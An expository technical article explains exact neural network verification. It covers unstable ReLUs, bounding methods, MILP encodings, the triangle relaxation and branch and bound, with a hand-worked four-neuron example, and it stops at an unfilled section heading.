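# Unstable ReLU neurons as a predictor of exact neural network verification cost

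## Exact verification and the two phases of a ReLU

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region. Verifiers, the programs that do this, finish quickly on some questions and run out of time on others, and users would like to know beforehand which will happen. Most of the networks under study contain ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Over a given region of inputs, some ReLUs always pass their number through, some always output zero, and some do either, depending on the input. A ReLU is unstable if the verifier's calculations cannot show that it behaves the same way over the whole region. Each unstable ReLU adds two cases that the verifier may have to check separately, so researchers widely treat the number of unstable ReLUs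 as the main predictor of running time.

### The verification problem

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix, a vector of constants called biases, and an activation function such as the ReLU. The layer multiplies its input by the weights, adds the biases and applies the activation function. An image classifier ends with one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

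No one can define mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a dog, so verification checks requirements that can be stated precisely. A standard one is local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer.

An image of a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a widely used collection of digit images, has 784 pixels, each a grey value between 0 and 1. For a radius of 0.1, the input region contains every image whose pixels are all within 0.1 of the original's and still between 0 and 1. The network must score 7 above the other nine digits on all of these images. Checking them one by one is infeasible, because setting each pixel to either end of its range already gives 2^784 images. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) describe a convenient way to restate such requirements. The margin is the score for 7 minus the highest rival score.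 The network is robust on the region exactly when the lowest margin over the region is above zero, which leaves a single function to minimise.

An instance consists of one network, one input region and one property to decide. In the field's annual competition, each instance also has a time limit. The 2026 competition awards ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives none for a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

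An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the margin from a relaxation, a looser version of the problem that is easier to solve. If the bound is positive, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may violate the property or the relaxation may be too loose to prove it. Given enough time, an exact (or "complete") verifier always proves the property or returns a counterexample.

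Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured the benefit of exact verification on one MNIST classifier at radius 0.1. A strong attack, which searches for misclassified images, succeeded on 4.11% of the test images, and the best earlier incomplete method could rule out misclassification for all but 5.82%. The share of images that could be misclassified therefore lay between those figures, and the exact verifier settled every test image and found it to be 4.38%. With a time limit, an exact verifier also leaves some instances undecided, but a longer limit lets it decide more of them. An incomplete verifier doesn't benefit from extra time in this way, so running time matters especially for exact verification.

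The guarantee applies to the method and assumes exact arithmetic, so software that implements the method can still give wrong answers. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built instances whose answers they could prove mathematically. At 0.999 times the largest safe radius, a number of verifiers wrongly reported counterexamples, mostly because of numerical tolerances. They also found a bug that made one popular verifier certify networks that were not robust, which its developers have since fixed.

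### Why fixed phases make the problem easy

A ReLU takes a number z, called its pre-activation, and outputs max(0, z). It has two phases. In the active phase, z is positive and the output is z. In the inactive phase, z is zero or negative and the output is 0. The output is a linear function of z within each phase, so a ReLU is non-linear only because it switches between them.

A small network from Bollig's lecture notes shows the effect. It has two inputs and three ReLUs, and it computes the larger of its inputs:

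y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

If the first two ReLUs are active and the last is inactive, then y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − 0 = x₁. If the first is also inactive, y = x₂. Each choice of phases makes the network a single linear formula (plus a constant, if there are biases), however many layers it has, because a chain of linear steps is linear. The conditions that produce those phases, such as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, are also linear inequalities.

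Finding the largest output under fixed phases therefore means maximising a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Let x₁ range over [0.2, 0.8] and x₂ over [0.3, 0.5]. With the first ReLU active, maximising x₁ subject to x₁ ≥ x₂ gives 0.8. With it inactive, maximising x₂ subject to x₂ ≥ x₁ gives 0.5. No other choice of phases can occur in this region (apart from ties at zero), so y never exceeds 0.8.

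Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, used this observation to prove that verification is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution can be checked quickly and a fast algorithm for the problem would give fast algorithms for a large family of other hard problems. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case. An earlier proof used an input that violates the property as the solution to check. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that inputs are real numbers, and the proof did not rule out inputs with too many digits to check quickly. They replaced the input with a list of phases, one per ReLU, which the checker uses to build and solve the linear program.

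Verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. Without such a limit, the problem is NP-hard (at least as difficult as the NP-complete problems), even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The difficulty comes from the choice of phases, not the continuum of possible images, so these results bear directly on the unstable count.

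### Bounds, and the ReLUs they settle

A network with n ReLUs has 2^n conceivable combinations of phases, but within a small input region most of them usually cannot occur. To rule some out, verifiers compute intermediate bounds, which are proved limits l and u on a neuron's pre-activation over the whole region. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is stably active, and if u ≤ 0, it is stably inactive. In both cases the verifier can replace it with a fixed linear function. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and an exact verifier must give it a binary variable or keep it as a possible branch in a search.

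Interval arithmetic is the way to get bounds with the least computation. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. The upper limit uses the opposite ends. In the example, the pre-activation x₁ − x₂ has l = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and u = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so its ReLU is unstable. The pre-activation x₂ lies in [0.3, 0.5], so its ReLU is stably active, and −x₂ lies in [−0.5, −0.3], so its ReLU is stably inactive. These bounds rule out all but two of the eight conceivable lists of phases.

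These bounds are as tight as possible. Inputs to the first layer vary independently, so the worst combination (x₁ = 0.2 together with x₂ = 0.5) is in the region, and for that reason Tjeng and colleagues use only interval arithmetic there. Deeper in the network, the method's bounds become too loose. If y feeds into a further ReLU with pre-activation y − 0.9, the three terms that make up y lie in [0, 0.5], [0.3, 0.5] and [0, 0], so interval arithmetic places y in [0.3, 1.0] and the new pre-activation in [−0.6, 0.1]. By the definition, the new ReLU is unstable. Yet the linear programs showed that y never exceeds 0.8, so the pre-activation never exceeds −0.1 and the ReLU is always inactive. Interval arithmetic reached 1.0 because it let x₂ be 0.3 in one term and 0.5 in the next. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020)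 describes the general pattern, in which the method ignores such dependencies and the resulting error grows with each layer.

A ReLU classified as unstable may be truly unstable, or its bounds may be too loose to show that it has only one phase in the region. The ReLU on x₁ − x₂ is truly unstable because it is active at (0.8, 0.3) and inactive at (0.2, 0.5). The ReLU on y − 0.9 has only one phase in the region, and better bounds would show this.

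### Why every count depends on a bounding method

Ideally, verifiers would count only the truly unstable ReLUs. Two inputs, one for each phase, are enough to show that a ReLU is truly unstable, but showing that it is stable requires an argument about all inputs, as Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) stress in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*. The direct approach is to minimise and maximise each pre-activation exactly, which requires solving two hard optimisation problems per neuron. Serra and colleagues combined these into a single problem for the whole network and ran a median of 183 times faster than the previous method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Even so, their wider networks had only two layers of 800 neurons.

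Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) prove in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* that deciding whether a ReLU is stable over an input region is NP-hard. Their proof attaches a ReLU to the output of an arbitrary single-output network, so that the output becomes the ReLU's pre-activation. Deciding whether this ReLU is stable is then as hard as deciding whether the output stays on one side of zero, which is already a verification problem. According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), it is NP-complete to decide whether even a network with one hidden layer and no biases ever outputs a positive number. This is the same as deciding whether a neuron in the second layer can ever be active.

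Published work therefore reports U as the number of ReLUs that a practical bounding method fails to prove stable. Valid bounds never label a truly unstable ReLU stable, so U is at least the number of truly unstable ReLUs. The choice of method affects U more on some networks than on others. Zhong and colleagues delete or merge the stable neurons before verification, so the size of the remaining network is an indirect measure of U. On a fully connected network with 1,536 ReLUs, a fast bounding method called CROWN left 992 neurons on average and took 0.14 seconds, while a slower variant, α-CROWN, left 901 and took 3.1 seconds. On one convolutional network, the two methods left 567 and 563. Troxell and colleagues compute their unstable fraction with plain interval arithmetic, so their figures are not comparable with counts from either method.

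### Three meanings of "main predictor"

People who call U the main predictor of verification time may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The number of unstable ReLUs, U, limits the worst-case cost of exact verification. Once the verifier has fixed the phases of all unstable ReLUs, only a linear program remains, and there are at most 2^U ways to fix them. A single linear program settles an instance with U = 0, while U = 20 allows about a million combinations. Zhou and colleagues note that stabilising ΔU neurons divides the worst-case search by 2^ΔU, so ten fewer unstable ReLUs make the maximum 1,024 times smaller. The actual search can be much smaller than this maximum. Botoeva and colleagues show that fixing one ReLU's phase forces another's often enough for a verifier to exploit it, and a single such dependency rules out a quarter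 of the 2^U combinations. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that when every hidden layer has just one neuron, the network has only polynomially many linear pieces and verification takes polynomial time, even if the network is deep and most of its ReLUs are unstable. Bounds also let a verifier discard whole groups of combinations at once. Tjeng and colleagues settled many instances with hundreds of unstable ReLUs within minutes, although searching anywhere near 2^U combinations would have been infeasible.

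A second claim is that, across a set of instances, those with more unstable ReLUs tend to take longer. This correlation between U and time can hold for reasons that have little to do with the case distinctions. Enlarging the radius of a robustness instance lowers every l and raises every u, which increases U. It also lowers the smallest margin and loosens the relaxations, and either change can slow a verifier independently of U. Troxell and colleagues treat the unstable fraction as one of five measures of difficulty. In their experiments, it had little effect on the timeout rate when the margin was sensitive to only a few input coordinates.

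The strongest claim is that changing U causes verification time to change. Testing it requires an intervention, such as training networks to have fewer unstable ReLUs or adding unstable ReLUs to a network without altering what it computes. Changing U alone is hard. Tighter bounds reduce U, but they also improve the relaxation of every ReLU that stays unstable, and Botoeva and colleagues say the search depends on both the number of unstable nodes and the tightness of the bounds. Time can also change while the unstable ReLUs stay the same. The reduction by Zhong and colleagues removes only stable neurons, yet it made the verifier α,β-CROWN run 1.52 times faster on average over twelve networks, and 2.52 times faster on the largest, where about 7,200 of 286,820 neurons remained. Some of the gain comes from each search step handling a smaller network, and some may come from the verifier splitting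 the problem differently on the smaller network.

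## A four-neuron network verified by hand

A network with four ReLUs is small enough to verify on paper, using the same main steps as a full-size verifier: bounding the neurons, counting the unstable ones, relaxing them and, where the relaxation is too loose, splitting the problem. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its first hidden layer has the pre-activations

a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂,

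and the outputs A = ReLU(a) and B = ReLU(b). Its second hidden layer has the pre-activations

c = 3.5 − A − B and d = 2.5 − A − B,

and the outputs C = ReLU(c) and D = ReLU(d). The property to prove is that C + D − 1 is positive for every input in the square. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, put every problem in this form by attaching the property to the network as extra layers.

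Both c and d fall as A + B rises, so the proof needs an upper bound on A + B. If a and b are both negative, the sum is 0. If only a is positive, the sum is x₁ + x₂. If only b is positive, it is x₁ − x₂, and if both are positive, it is 2x₁. None of these can exceed 2, so c is at least 1.5 and d is at least 0.5. Since c and d are both positive, the output C + D − 1 equals 5 − 2(A + B), which is at least 1. The property is therefore true, and the output reaches its minimum of 1 along the edge x₁ = 1.

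### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are already linear equations, so only the ReLUs need translating. Let x be a ReLU's pre-activation, y its output, and l and u its lower and upper bounds, with l < 0 < u. Let z now stand for a binary variable, which can only be 0 or 1. Tjeng and colleagues replace y = max(0, x) with these constraints:

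- y ≤ x − l(1 − z)
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ uz
- y ≥ 0
- z ∈ {0, 1}

Setting z = 0 gives the inactive phase. The constraint y ≤ uz becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 implies y = 0. Then y ≥ x implies x ≤ 0. The remaining constraint becomes x ≥ l, which was already known.

Setting z = 1 gives the active phase. The top constraint becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x forces y = x, and y ≥ 0 then forces x ≥ 0. The constraint y ≤ uz becomes y ≤ u, which was also already known. At x = 0, z can take either value, and both give y = 0.

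For the ReLU on a, the bounds are −2 and 2, so the constraints are A ≤ a + 2(1 − z), A ≥ a, A ≤ 2z and A ≥ 0. At the input (1, 1), a is 2. Setting z = 0 would require A to be at most 0 and at least 2, so z must be 1, which gives the correct output A = 2.

A stable ReLU needs no binary variable. Suppose l = 0.5. Then z = 0 would require both y ≤ 0 and y ≥ x ≥ 0.5, which is impossible. Since z must be 1, the verifier omits it and writes y = x. If u ≤ 0, it writes y = 0. The MILP therefore has one binary variable per unstable neuron, U in total.

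To complete the encoding, the verifier sets the solver to either minimize C + D − 1 or find any solution with C + D − 1 ≤ 0. Such a solution gives values of x₁ and x₂ that break the property. If no such solution exists, the property holds.

### The triangle relaxation

A MILP is hard to solve because of its whole-number variables. If z may take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program. Its feasible points include all those of the MILP and some others, so its minimum is no higher than the MILP's and is still a valid lower bound for the network.

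A little algebra removes z altogether. The constraint y ≤ uz requires z to be at least y/u. Because l is negative, the constraint y ≤ x − l(1 − z) is loosest when z is as small as possible, so the best choice is z = y/u. Substituting it gives y ≤ x − l + ly/u, which rearranges to

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, it encloses a triangle whose third corner is (0, 0). The ReLU's graph follows the two lower sides. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced these three constraints in a verifier called Planet, so many papers call them the Planet relaxation.

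The triangle is tallest at x = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows values up to −ul/(u − l). This height is the largest error that relaxing one ReLU can introduce. Zhou and colleagues call a neuron stable if the gap between the lower and upper edges of its relaxation is zero everywhere, and unstable otherwise.

The ReLUs on a and b both have input bounds −2 and 2, so the relaxation gives A ≤ a/2 + 1 and B ≤ b/2 + 1. Each of these lines is 1 above the ReLU at zero. Since a + b = 2x₁, adding the two inequalities gives A + B ≤ x₁ + 2. The relaxation therefore allows A + B to reach 3, although the true maximum is 2. At the input (1, 0), for example, A and B are both 1, but the relaxation allows 1.5 for each.

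### Three counts for the same network

Interval arithmetic bounds A and B separately, each between 0 and 2, so it bounds their sum between 0 and 4. Then c can be as low as −0.5 and d as low as −1.5, and all four ReLUs appear unstable.

The triangle relaxation limits the sum to 3. Now c is at least 0.5, so its ReLU is stably active and C = c. The lower bound on d is −0.5, so its ReLU still counts as unstable, which leaves three unstable ReLUs.

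Exact bounds use the true maximum of 2, which gives d a lower bound of 0.5 and leaves only the ReLUs on a and b unstable. Both are truly unstable, since a is positive at (1, 1) and negative at (−1, −1), and b is positive at (1, −1) and negative at (−1, 1).

| Bounding method | Range of c | Range of d | Unstable ReLUs | Phase combinations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.5 to 3.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | 4 (a, b, c, d) | 16 |
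| Triangle relaxation | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 3 (a, b, d) | 8 |
| Exact | 1.5 to 3.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 2 (a, b) | 4 |

Only four combinations can occur, because c and d are always positive and a and b take all four pairs of signs. The exact count is also four, but finding the exact bound on d required checking the four sign cases of a and b, and that check was already enough to prove the property.

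The next step is to compute a lower bound on the output at the root, the whole problem before any split. With the bounds from the triangle relaxation, C equals c, and the constraints on D include D ≥ 0 and D ≥ d. The output falls as A + B rises, so its minimum is at A + B = 3, where c = 0.5 and d = −0.5. C is then 0.5 and D can be 0, which gives an output of 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. This is below zero, so the root relaxation does not prove the property.

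The bounds from interval arithmetic give the same root bound, −0.5. They add a triangle for C to the relaxation, but minimising C + D uses only the lower sides of the triangles for C and D, which do not depend on l or u. Lowering the number of unstable neurons from four to three therefore halves the number of allowed combinations but does not change the root bound.

With the exact bounds, the result depends on how the verifier uses them. If it keeps d ≥ 0.5 as a constraint, then A + B can be at most 2 and the root bound is 1, which proves the property at once. If it uses the bound only to classify the ReLU as active, it replaces D with d and drops the constraint. The relaxation then still allows A + B = 3, where D = d = −0.5, and the output falls to 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −1. Here a lower unstable count comes with a worse root bound. Zhou and colleagues' MILP avoids this problem by keeping the bounds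 l and u as constraints for every neuron.

The error at the root comes from relaxing A and B separately. In *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues relax the two ReLUs of a network with the same first layer together, which adds the constraint 2A + 2B − a − b ≤ 2. Since a + b = 2x₁, this means A + B ≤ 1 + x₁, so the sum cannot exceed 2. Their example requires showing that A + 2B ≤ 4. The triangle relaxations give an upper bound of 5, and the joint relaxation gives exactly 4. In the network here, the same constraint raises the root bound from −0.5 to 1, so no search is needed.

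Computing the best joint relaxation of n ReLUs requires combining 2ⁿ cases, so Singh and colleagues mostly relax groups of two or three. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, they computed a box that contains all possible outputs for a small input region. The box's volume was about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ when they relaxed each ReLU separately with a triangle, 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three.

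### Branch and bound on phases

When the root bound does not prove the property, an exact verifier splits the problem. Bunel and colleagues describe this procedure, called branch and bound, as a loop. The verifier divides an open subproblem, for instance by choosing an unstable ReLU and requiring its pre-activation to be at most zero in one part and at least zero in the other. It then computes a lower bound for each part. If the bound is above zero, that part contains no counterexample and the verifier discards it. Otherwise the part stays open for further splitting. The verifier also evaluates the real network at chosen inputs and stops if it finds a counterexample, which is an input that gives an output of zero or less.

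Bunel and colleagues show that earlier verifiers that looked different, including Planet and Reluplex, are special cases of this loop. A MILP solver also follows the same loop, since fixing z at 0 or 1 is the same as fixing a neuron's phase. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers are based on branch and bound.

The root and all the subproblems are the nodes of a tree, and its leaves are the subproblems that the verifier did not split further. For the four-neuron network, the search goes as follows if the verifier keeps the bounds from the triangle relaxation throughout and splits neuron a first.

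| Phases fixed | Largest A + B allowed | Lower bound on C + D − 1 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (root) | 3 | −0.5 | Split a |
| a ≤ 0 | 2 | 1 | Discard |
| a ≥ 0 | 3 | −0.5 | Split b |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | 2 | 1 | Discard |
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | 2 | 1 | Discard |

When a ≤ 0, A is 0 and the relaxation limits B to 2, so the output is at least 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1. When a ≥ 0, A equals a, but the relaxation allows A = 2 and B = 1 at the input (1, 1). Splitting on a therefore does not help in this branch, and the verifier must also split on b. If b ≤ 0, then A + B = x₁ + x₂, and if b ≥ 0, then A + B = 2x₁. Both are at most 2. The proof has three leaves and five nodes, and the verifier never fixes the phase of d.

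Splitting d first goes much worse, because both branches stay open. In the branch d ≤ 0, A + B must be at least 2.5. No real input satisfies this, but the relaxation allows sums up to 3, so the lower bound on the output is −0.5. In the branch d ≥ 0, A + B is at most 2.5 and D equals d, so the output is at least 5 − 2 × 2.5 = 0, which does not prove that it is positive.

The verifier then has to split a and b inside both branches. Under d ≤ 0, each of the three leaves limits A + B to 2 but also requires it to reach 2.5, so the linear program has no solution and the verifier discards the leaf. Ehlers's verifier also records such contradictions as rules, so the search does not examine the same combination of phases again. Under d ≥ 0, the three leaves have a lower bound of 1. This tree has six leaves and eleven nodes in total, more than twice as many nodes as the other tree.

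The difference comes from where the relaxation is inexact. At the root minimum, d is −0.5 and D is 0, which is what a ReLU would output. The relaxation is wrong there only for A and B, so fixing the phase of d does not correct any error at that point. The unstable count weights all three neurons equally, although only two of them cause the loose bound. Verifiers' rules for choosing which neuron to split matter because a poor choice can repeat the same work in several branches.

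### Changing only the threshold

Changing the threshold t can make the property C + D − t > 0 easier or harder to verify on the same network. The example so far has t = 1. Changing t does not affect a, b, c or d, so their bounds stay the same and the unstable count under the triangle relaxation is still three.

With t = 0, the root bound is 0.5, so the verifier proves the property with a single relaxation and no splits. With t = 1, the root bound is −0.5, so the verifier needs the five-node tree. With t = 2.5, the property is false. At the input (1, 1), A is 2 and B is 0, so C is 1.5, D is 0.5 and the output is −0.5.

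A verifier can find this counterexample at the root, without branching. In the relaxation, A + B reaches 3 only where x₁ = 1, so the linear program's solution must lie on that edge. In the real network, A + B is 2 everywhere on that edge, and C + D is 2. Evaluating the network at the linear program's solution therefore gives −0.5.

The root relaxation proves every property with t below 0.5. For t from 0.5 up to, but not including, 2, the property is true, but the verifier has to branch. For t of 2 or more, the property is false. The cost goes from one node to five and back to one, while U stays constant. The difference between these cases is how the threshold compares with the relaxed minimum of C + D, which is 0.5, and the true minimum, which is 2.

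The count is independent of the threshold t only if the verifier computes its bounds without using the property. Ehlers adds the condition for a counterexample to the linear programs that tighten the bounds. The verifier then needs to consider only inputs that might break the property, so the bounds can be tighter and the count can vary with t.

### Where the 2^U ceiling comes from

The tree also shows why U limits the computation the search needs. Each split fixes the phase of one unstable ReLU. A ReLU that is stable at the root stays stable in every subproblem, because a subproblem covers only part of the original region. After at most U splits along any path, no unstable ReLU remains, and the linear program gives a final answer for that subproblem.

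A tree in which every path has at most U splits has at most 2^U leaves and 2^(U+1) − 1 nodes. If the verifier takes at most time T per node, the whole search takes at most (2^(U+1) − 1) × T. Under the triangle relaxation, three neurons in the four-neuron network are unstable, so the tree has at most eight leaves and fifteen nodes. The actual proof used three leaves and five nodes.

The upper bound applies to verifiers that split on neuron phases and never fix the same neuron twice on a path. Some verifiers instead split the range of an input, for example into x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 0. Such a split may not fix any neuron's phase, so U does not limit the number of splits in the same way.

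The number of inputs also limits how many phase combinations can occur. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches phase along a hyperplane, which is a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. Here the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cut the input square into four pieces. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) recalls the classical result that m hyperplanes in d dimensions create at most on the order of m^d pieces, as well as at most 2^m. With two inputs and 20 truly unstable neurons in the first layer, the exact maximum is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 pieces, while 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. No input produces most of these combinations, even though every neuron takes both phases somewhere in the region.

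Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) cover deeper networks in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. A network with ℓ layers including the output layer, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. A verifier can list and check every piece in polynomial time if the number of layers and inputs is fixed, however large U is. Froese and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems need exponential time. If the depth can grow without limit, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

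*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows a similar limit for newly initialised networks, where the average number of phase combinations is bounded by the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, whatever the depth. In the paper's experiments, the bound also held during training.

These results help most when the network has few inputs. For a network with 1,000 neurons and MNIST's 784 input pixels, the limit would be on the order of 1,000⁷⁸⁴, which has more than 2,300 digits. Even if all 1,000 neurons were unstable, 2^U would have only 302 digits, so 2^U is usually the smaller of the two limits for image classifiers.

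### Why the ceiling is not a lower bound

In an appendix to *Clip-and-Verify*, a method for tightening bounds during the search, Zhou and colleagues state that there are at most 2^U phase combinations. They conclude that any exact verifier that distinguishes phases faces Ω(2^U) subproblems in the worst case, where Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". This lower bound does not follow from the upper bound. The four-neuron proof, for instance, needed fewer subproblems than its upper bound because it settled the case a ≤ 0 without considering b or d.

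The words "in the worst case" weaken the claim, but the argument still does not support it. A worst-case lower bound requires a family of instances, one for each size, and a proof that every allowed search on them is long. The appendix contains no such family. NP-hardness does not fill this gap, because it does not imply that the cost must grow as quickly as 2^U.

Reducing U lowers the worst-case size of the search but may not shorten the actual search. In the example, switching from interval bounds to the triangle relaxation halves the worst case, but the verifier still needs five nodes.

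An example by the mathematician Robert Jeroslow, which *U-Examples* (2026) proves in a few lines, gives a lower bound on the size of a branch-and-bound tree. It has n variables, where n is odd, and each must be 0 or 1. Twice their sum must equal n, which is impossible because twice a whole number is even. The relaxation allows any value between 0 and 1, so if the solver has fixed at most (n − 1)/2 of the variables, the others can still make the sum right. With three variables, the sum must be 1.5, and after the solver sets one variable to 1, the other two can be 0.25 each. The solver therefore cannot discard any node down to depth (n − 1)/2, and the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) − 1 nodes, or 2,097,151 for 41 variables.

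This bound holds only for a solver that branches on one variable at a time. If the solver can instead split the problem into "the sum is at most (n − 1)/2" and "the sum is at least (n + 1)/2", the tree has only three nodes, because neither side has a solution. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021) reports that similar examples by Vašek Chvátal also need exponentially large trees when the solver branches on single variables, but only small ones when it can branch on sums. It also cites a proof that for certain random integer programs, even trees that branch on single variables have polynomial size with good probability. The number of binary variables alone therefore does not determine the size of the tree.

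Verifiers that split on phases branch on one variable at a time, so their searches can be long. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that hard cases can survive small random changes to the weights, so they do not all depend on exact coincidences among the weights. The proof starts from a logical formula of m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions on true-or-false variables. It builds a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. The network's largest output is (m − k)/3, where k is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Finding this maximum is therefore as hard as finding an assignment that satisfies the most clauses.

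Soltanalian then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. For the formulas in the proof, the noise changes the verification answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). So unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network after such noise.

Even these networks do not need 2^U subproblems. Three of the four ReLUs for each clause switch phase where one input crosses 0.5. For a formula with n variables, at most n splits along a path determine which side of 0.5 each input is on, and this fixes the phases of all these ReLUs. The fourth ReLU for each clause enters the output with a negative weight, so the triangle relaxation is exact for it when the verifier maximises the output. The search therefore needs at most 2^n leaves. In Soltanalian's numerical checks, no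 formula had more than seven variables, so at most 128 leaves are enough for any instance. The largest network had 188 ReLUs, all unstable if each clause uses three different variables, which gives a ceiling of 2¹⁸⁸. The theorem concerns networks constructed to be difficult, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

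## The MILP study that tied solve time to unstable ReLUs

The claim that unstable ReLUs determine verification time usually goes back to the MILP verifier that Tjeng and colleagues presented in 2017 and again, with more experiments, at ICLR in 2019. The earlier papers they knew of had applied exact verifiers to MNIST classifiers with at most 200 units. Their verifier handled an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs in 2017 and a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units in 2019.

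The MILP study concluded that solve time correlates less strongly with the total number of ReLUs than with the number of ReLUs the verifier cannot prove stable and the number of labels (possible answers) it cannot rule out.

### Progressive tightening

The verifier needs bounds l and u for every ReLU before it can set up the MILP, and it must decide how much time to spend on them. Build time is the time it spends computing bounds, and solve time is the time it spends on the MILP itself. Loose bounds are quick to compute but leave more binary variables and weaker relaxations, so a shorter build can lead to a longer solve. Progressive tightening saves build time by using slow methods only on neurons where they could still change the MILP. The verifier goes through the layers in order and treats each ReLU as follows:

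1. It computes l and u with interval arithmetic. In the first hidden layer it stops here, because these bounds are already exact.
2. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the phase is settled and the verifier moves on to the next ReLU.
3. Otherwise it solves linear programs that minimise and maximise the pre-activation, with the triangle relaxation in place of every unstable ReLU in earlier layers. It stops as soon as one of the new bounds settles the phase.
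4. If the phase is still open, the ReLU gets a binary variable.

In the four-neuron network, the verifier uses only interval bounds for a and b because they are in the first layer. For c, one linear program raises the lower bound from −0.5 to 0.5, which proves that c is always active, so the verifier does not need a tighter upper bound. The linear programs do not determine the phase of d, so d gets a binary variable.

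Tjeng and colleagues also describe a slower procedure that keeps the binary variables of earlier layers and solves a MILP for each bound. For d, it would find the exact lower bound of 0.5. The solver can stop such a MILP early and still return a valid bound. Users choose the slowest procedure the verifier may use, which was the linear program in the experiments.

With that setting, stopping early does not weaken the final MILP. The relaxation of the whole network contains every constraint in the linear program for c, so it implies c ≥ 0.5 even if the verifier never computes that bound. The relaxation does not imply the exact bound d ≥ 0.5, so adding that constraint improved the root bound in the hand-worked example.

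### Removing one part of the verifier at a time

Tjeng and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of their verifier one at a time to see how much each contributed. They used the MNIST classifier for which they had found an exact error of 4.38%, which has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a fully connected layer of 100 units. For each test image, the verifier had to decide whether the network was robust at radius 0.1. The full verifier took a mean of 3.44 seconds to compute bounds and 0.08 seconds to solve the MILP. It explored about two search nodes per image and settled every image.

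In one test, the verifier computed bounds that held for every possible image, with each pixel anywhere between 0 and 1, although the property concerned only images within 0.1 of the original. Mean solve time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the mean number of search nodes rose from about 2 to 650. The solver solves a linear program at each node, so the larger search accounts for the extra time, at roughly 0.09 seconds per node.

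Another test used a symmetric formulation, which replaces the separate lower and upper bounds, l and u, with one number M, the larger of −l and u. With the binary variable relaxed, the largest output this formulation allows for a pre-activation x is (x + M)/2 instead of u(x − l)/(u − l). For l = −0.1 and u = 2, the error at x = 0 grows from 0.095 to 1, even though the ReLU counts as one unstable neuron either way.

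Without separate bounds, the verifier took an average of 4,465 seconds to build each MILP and 133 seconds to solve it, exploring 1,279 nodes on average. It reached the 1,200-second time limit on 3% of the images. The build was probably slow because the loose relaxations also enter the linear programs for later layers, so the verifier settles fewer ReLU phases early.

These tests kept the network, images and property the same, so they are better evidence of cause than a comparison between different networks. They still do not isolate the effect of the unstable count, because looser bounds also weaken the relaxations.

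### Five networks and two candidate predictors

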